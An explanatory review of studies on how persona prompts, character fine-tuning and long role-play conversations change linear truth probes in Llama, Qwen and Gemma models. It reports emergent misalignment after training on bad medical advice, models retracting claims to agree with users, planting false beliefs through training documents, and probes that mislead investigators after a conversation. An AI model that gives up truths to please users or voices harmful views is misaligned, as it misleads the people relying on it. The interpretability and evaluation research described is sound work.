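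They ran the main tests on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated many of them on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, Llama answered in character every time with the system prompt and 98.4 per cent of the time after light fine-tuning. With the biographical facts alone, it did so only about half the time.

To measure what a model treats as true, they trained linear probes on 1,600 plain statements, half of them true. Fine-tuning can change a model's truth direction, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. They rescaled the probe scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1.

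### "Are you sure?"

The researchers also presented one of the false claims as the model's own statement, phrased as Darwin might have said it, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the character then defended the claim, retracted it or hedged. In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

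The table gives the results for Llama. The last row is a comparison with "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples (here, bad medical advice) leads it to express harmful views on unrelated subjects.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
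| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After light fine-tuning, the model spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up his errors when challenged. By contrast, the lightly trained models defended 64.9 per cent of the true statements their characters would have accepted. The prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, which might explain why he backed down. But as far as Darwin knew, the ether was as real as many of the things he was right about, so modesty alone should have made him give up his errors and his correct beliefs about equally often. The difference suggests that the model's modern knowledge affected its replies.

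Challenging a claim therefore gives weak evidence about whether it is true. Suppose that half of a character's claims are true and that he defends them at these rates. A claim he defends is true 82 per cent of the time, and one he doesn't defend is true 29 per cent of the time. One challenge provides about 0.2 of the 1 bit needed to settle whether a claim is true.

Some of the retractions may reflect a preference for agreeing with the user over being truthful. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), a study of how models' answers change under pressure, cites earlier evidence that assistants can have this preference. It treats the reply after a challenge as a fact about the model's behaviour, and says that identifying what the model represents internally requires separate evidence.

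The challenge works much less well after Open Character Training. That model defended 62 per cent of false claims, so even if it defended every true one, a defended claim would be true only about 62 per cent of the time, given equal numbers of each. For the misaligned model, a successful defence counts against a claim, because the model defended 56 per cent of falsehoods but only 35 per cent of ordinary truths. It also defended falsehoods about harmless subjects at high rates, although their probe scores had hardly moved. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the challenge measures a general rigidity in these models rather than something specific to their harmful views.

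### Three numbers that measure different things

The probe scores in the table each measure something different, so they aren't steps on one scale. The +0.05 is the rise in the score of falsehoods the character believed. The +0.124 is how much those falsehoods gained relative to the falsehoods he rejected. The +0.28 is the rise for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, which moved the most.

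Another problem is that the +0.124 was measured at layer 30. Between layers 24 and 30, the researchers' original probe did no better than guessing on ordinary true and false statements in chat format. At layer 56, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92. The gain from Open Character Training at that layer was +0.201, while the same measure for light fine-tuning was within 0.04 of zero. So deeper training seems to have changed more than the model's words, and the +0.124 may understate the change.

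The small effect of light fine-tuning is less surprising given that all 15 characters answered the same 300 questions, including "What is a smell that takes you back somewhere?" Questions general enough for both Herodotus and Nixon can't have taught the model much about the ether. Open Character Training started from a description of the character's worldview, so the two methods differed in what they taught as well as how deeply they taught it.

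After light fine-tuning, falsehoods that the characters believed scored an average of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths they accepted. Training accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.43. Statements about the ether appear in serious books and sound like science, which may be enough to raise their scores.

### Protection gaps

Sturgeon and colleagues also report much larger numbers for the same shallow role-play. Their "protection gap" is the change in score for falsehoods the character believed minus the change for falsehoods he rejected. At layer 56 of Llama, the gap was +0.86 with a system prompt and +0.93 after light fine-tuning. These figures use the probe's raw scores, so they can't be compared with the +0.05.

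The gap can grow even if no false statement moves closer to true. The next table shows the average change in raw scores at layer 30 across the 15 characters.

| Kind of statement | System prompt | Light fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| False, character would have believed it | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, character would have rejected it | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, character would have accepted it | −1.61 | −1.00 |
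| Simple fact, true in any era | −2.38 | −2.55 |

Every score fell, and scores for simple facts fell most. Scores for the falsehoods Darwin believed fell least, so they rose relative to the others but not in absolute terms. For light fine-tuning, the gap at this layer was only about 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for rejected falsehoods and 1 is its average for accepted truths.

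The gap shows that the role affects falsehoods differently depending on whether the character would have believed them, but it doesn't measure how firmly the model holds the character's beliefs. Open Character Training had a gap of +0.56, smaller than light fine-tuning's, although the model defended its falsehoods more than four times as often.

Some of the gap has little to do with the particular character. On Llama, 32 biographical facts about the right person produced a gap of +0.88 at layer 30, compared with +0.67 for 32 facts about the other characters and about +0.35 for encyclopedia facts. On Qwen, however, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

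In another test, a probe distinguished the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the model represents what Darwin would accept separately from what is true, much as the models trained on Alice and Bob represented both characters' answers. But the language model that wrote the statements had different instructions for each set, so the probe may have detected differences in wording.

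### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where the scores changed completely. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. For each yes-or-no question, they supplied both answers and recorded the model's activations as it processed "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a direction that separated factual answers from false ones.

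If φ(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q along this direction, they measured how well it separated a set of questions by the margin

Σ [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, false answer)].

The margin is positive when factual answers mostly score higher and negative when false answers do. If a question's factual answer scores 2 and its false answer scores −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3.

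In a preliminary test, Gemma was told that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. It was also given two examples, including the false statement that the Earth is larger than the sun. Its accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 11.8 per cent, and the margin on science questions became negative. Gemma had obviously not forgotten any science in three short exchanges, so the direction was probably tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, like some of the probes trained on Alice's answers.

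Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training examples and fitted a new direction. This direction had to rank the factual answer higher whether the model was supposed to give that answer or its opposite.

They then replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god. The margin for questions about each conversation's subject became negative, even on the new direction. Gemma's accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero. Its accuracy on general facts was still 95 per cent after either conversation, and the margin for those facts stayed positive.

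The general facts stay stable partly because the researchers chose the layer for how well it separated general questions in several settings, including these conversations. But they found much the same pattern across later layers, so this choice doesn't explain the reversal for the other questions.

Two further experiments suggest that the role a model plays affects what it treats as true more than the subject does. When Gemma read a script of two models arguing about whether they were conscious, its scores swung back and forth with the side it was playing. A science fiction story about people living inside the sun barely changed its scores on questions about the story. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma had more effect, though much less than the conversations. In the story experiments, Gemma had supposedly written the text at the user's request, so it was playing an author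 rather than one of the characters.

Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, not that its underlying knowledge has changed.

### Why Darwin's ether stayed false

In both papers, role-play leaves general knowledge mostly intact. The results differ for claims that belong to the role. Whether the model treated these as true hardly changed in Llama after light fine-tuning but reversed in Gemma.

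The subject matter may explain part of this. When the model plays a conscious machine, the "you" in a question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) may refer to the character, which can change the question's meaning. The question also has no settled answer, although the researchers counted "no" as factual. Whether light travels through an ether, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is speaking. But the chakra conversation was meant to have less ambiguous answers, and the scores reversed there too.

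Llama also had much less reason to adopt the character's opinions. Its prompt described Darwin but contained no arguments for the ether, whereas Gemma's transcript included several replies in which Gemma appeared to commit itself to claims about chakras.

The researchers also read the activations in different places. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's message and read the activations at its last token. Lampinen and colleagues read them at the model's "Yes" or "No", where the model may represent whether the answer suits its role. von Klinski and colleagues object that when the user supplies the statements, it is unclear whether the model would have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues say their results changed little when they put the statements in the model's reply.

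The position at which a probe reads the model can make a large difference. Von Klinski and colleagues put right and wrong answers after the same character's prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.607 when it read the last word of the statement, and 0.898 when it was trained and tested on the marker that ends the message. The effect of context also varies by layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth directions with and without added context in four models and found that they were roughly at right angles in early layers and converged in the middle ones.

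The choice of training examples matters at least as much. Von Klinski and colleagues repeated their test on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used. Their new probe had an AUROC of 0.900, while earlier probes ranged from 0.116 to 0.934.

Both of these studies of Gemma used a probe that read the model's own reply and whose training covered instructions to answer wrongly, so those features probably don't explain the different results. A one-line prompt making Gemma a medieval physician didn't reverse the scores, but a long conversation about chakras did. The most likely cause is that the model had already argued for the claims, and it may have helped that some questions were about the speaker. A direct test would be to have the model defend the ether as Darwin for ten exchanges and then measure the probe's score. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single exchanges, and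 they name longer conversations as future work.

In their results for individual characters, some roles seem harder than others, even in one exchange. On Gemma 3, their probe scored 0.976 for the medieval physician but only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They suggest that novels describe such worlds so fully and consistently that the model's knowledge of them becomes entangled with its knowledge of the real world.

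### Belief, likelihood or coherence

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what their probes and questions measure, and acknowledge that the probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a direction that matches factuality in one setting will keep that meaning in another. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), by Stefan Schouten and others, had already reported a related problem. Context that should have been irrelevant to a sentence's truth still moved the sentence noticeably along the directions their probes had found.

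von Klinski and colleagues tested two of the rival explanations on probes trained only on plain true and false statements, which is also how Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs. To test likelihood, they played a quiz with the model in which false answers earned points, until the false answer to the next question was the more probable one. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe still ranked the correct answers higher, with an AUROC of 0.982, so it wasn't simply tracking likelihood.

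To test the character's belief, the model was told that it was playing Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and that its answer might agree or disagree with her. Probes trained with the same method had an AUROC of 0.621 on Llama, 0.906 on Gemma 3 and 0.001 on the newer Gemma 4 31B. The probe usually ranked the right answer above Nora's on Gemma 3, but almost always did the opposite on Gemma 4.

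Coherence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues cite a theory by Shauli Ravfogel and others that truth directions may arise because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in the training text, and false ones near false ones. A direction learned this way would show which statements belong together. After several pages praising chakras, another claim for their power fits the text and a denial doesn't. This would explain both the reversal and why it doesn't affect general facts, though neither paper tests it.

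*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that no current measure can distinguish a model that believes something from one that is role-playing the belief. The author thinks harmful beliefs are slightly better for testing, since a model may refuse to role-play them. Someone who only wants the right answer about the ether doesn't need to make this distinction, as long as something in the model's replies or activations varies with the truth.

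### When to challenge the character and when to read its activations

Both methods can recover settled facts from a character created by only a short prompt or light fine-tuning. Challenging the character doesn't require access to the model's activations, but researchers need to compare its answers with how often it defends claims known to be true.

If the role exists only in the prompt, it is easier to remove the prompt. Replaying the chakra conversation didn't change any of Gemma's parameters, so in a new conversation it should again answer 77.8 per cent of the chakra questions correctly. The knowledge remained in those parameters throughout, even though neither Gemma's answers nor the fitted direction showed it.

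Even after training, changing the speaker's name is sometimes enough to change what a model treats as true. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training a model on documents saying that Qwen3 believes some false claim. The model then acted as if it believed the claim when its system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user.

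After deeper character training, reading the activations is the better choice, because the model defends most of the character's errors. In the activations, the falsehoods Darwin believed had moved closer to true than the falsehoods he rejected, but only by about a fifth of the distance between false and true. The training had also turned the truth direction well away from the original, so a probe fitted before the training may mislead, and fitting a new one requires statements already known to be true or false.

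Neither method is reliable after a long conversation in which the model has argued for the claim in question. Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly, and the false answers scored higher along the direction. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the scores moved back towards the truth, but the true answers still didn't score higher than the false ones. They also pushed the activations in a direction that normally made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes", but after the chakra conversation this made it more likely to answer "No".

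Testing the probe on facts that everyone knows wouldn't reveal the problem. During the chakra conversation, Gemma's scores for basic science would still look right, so an investigator who didn't know the answers about chakras could easily trust the probe on those too.
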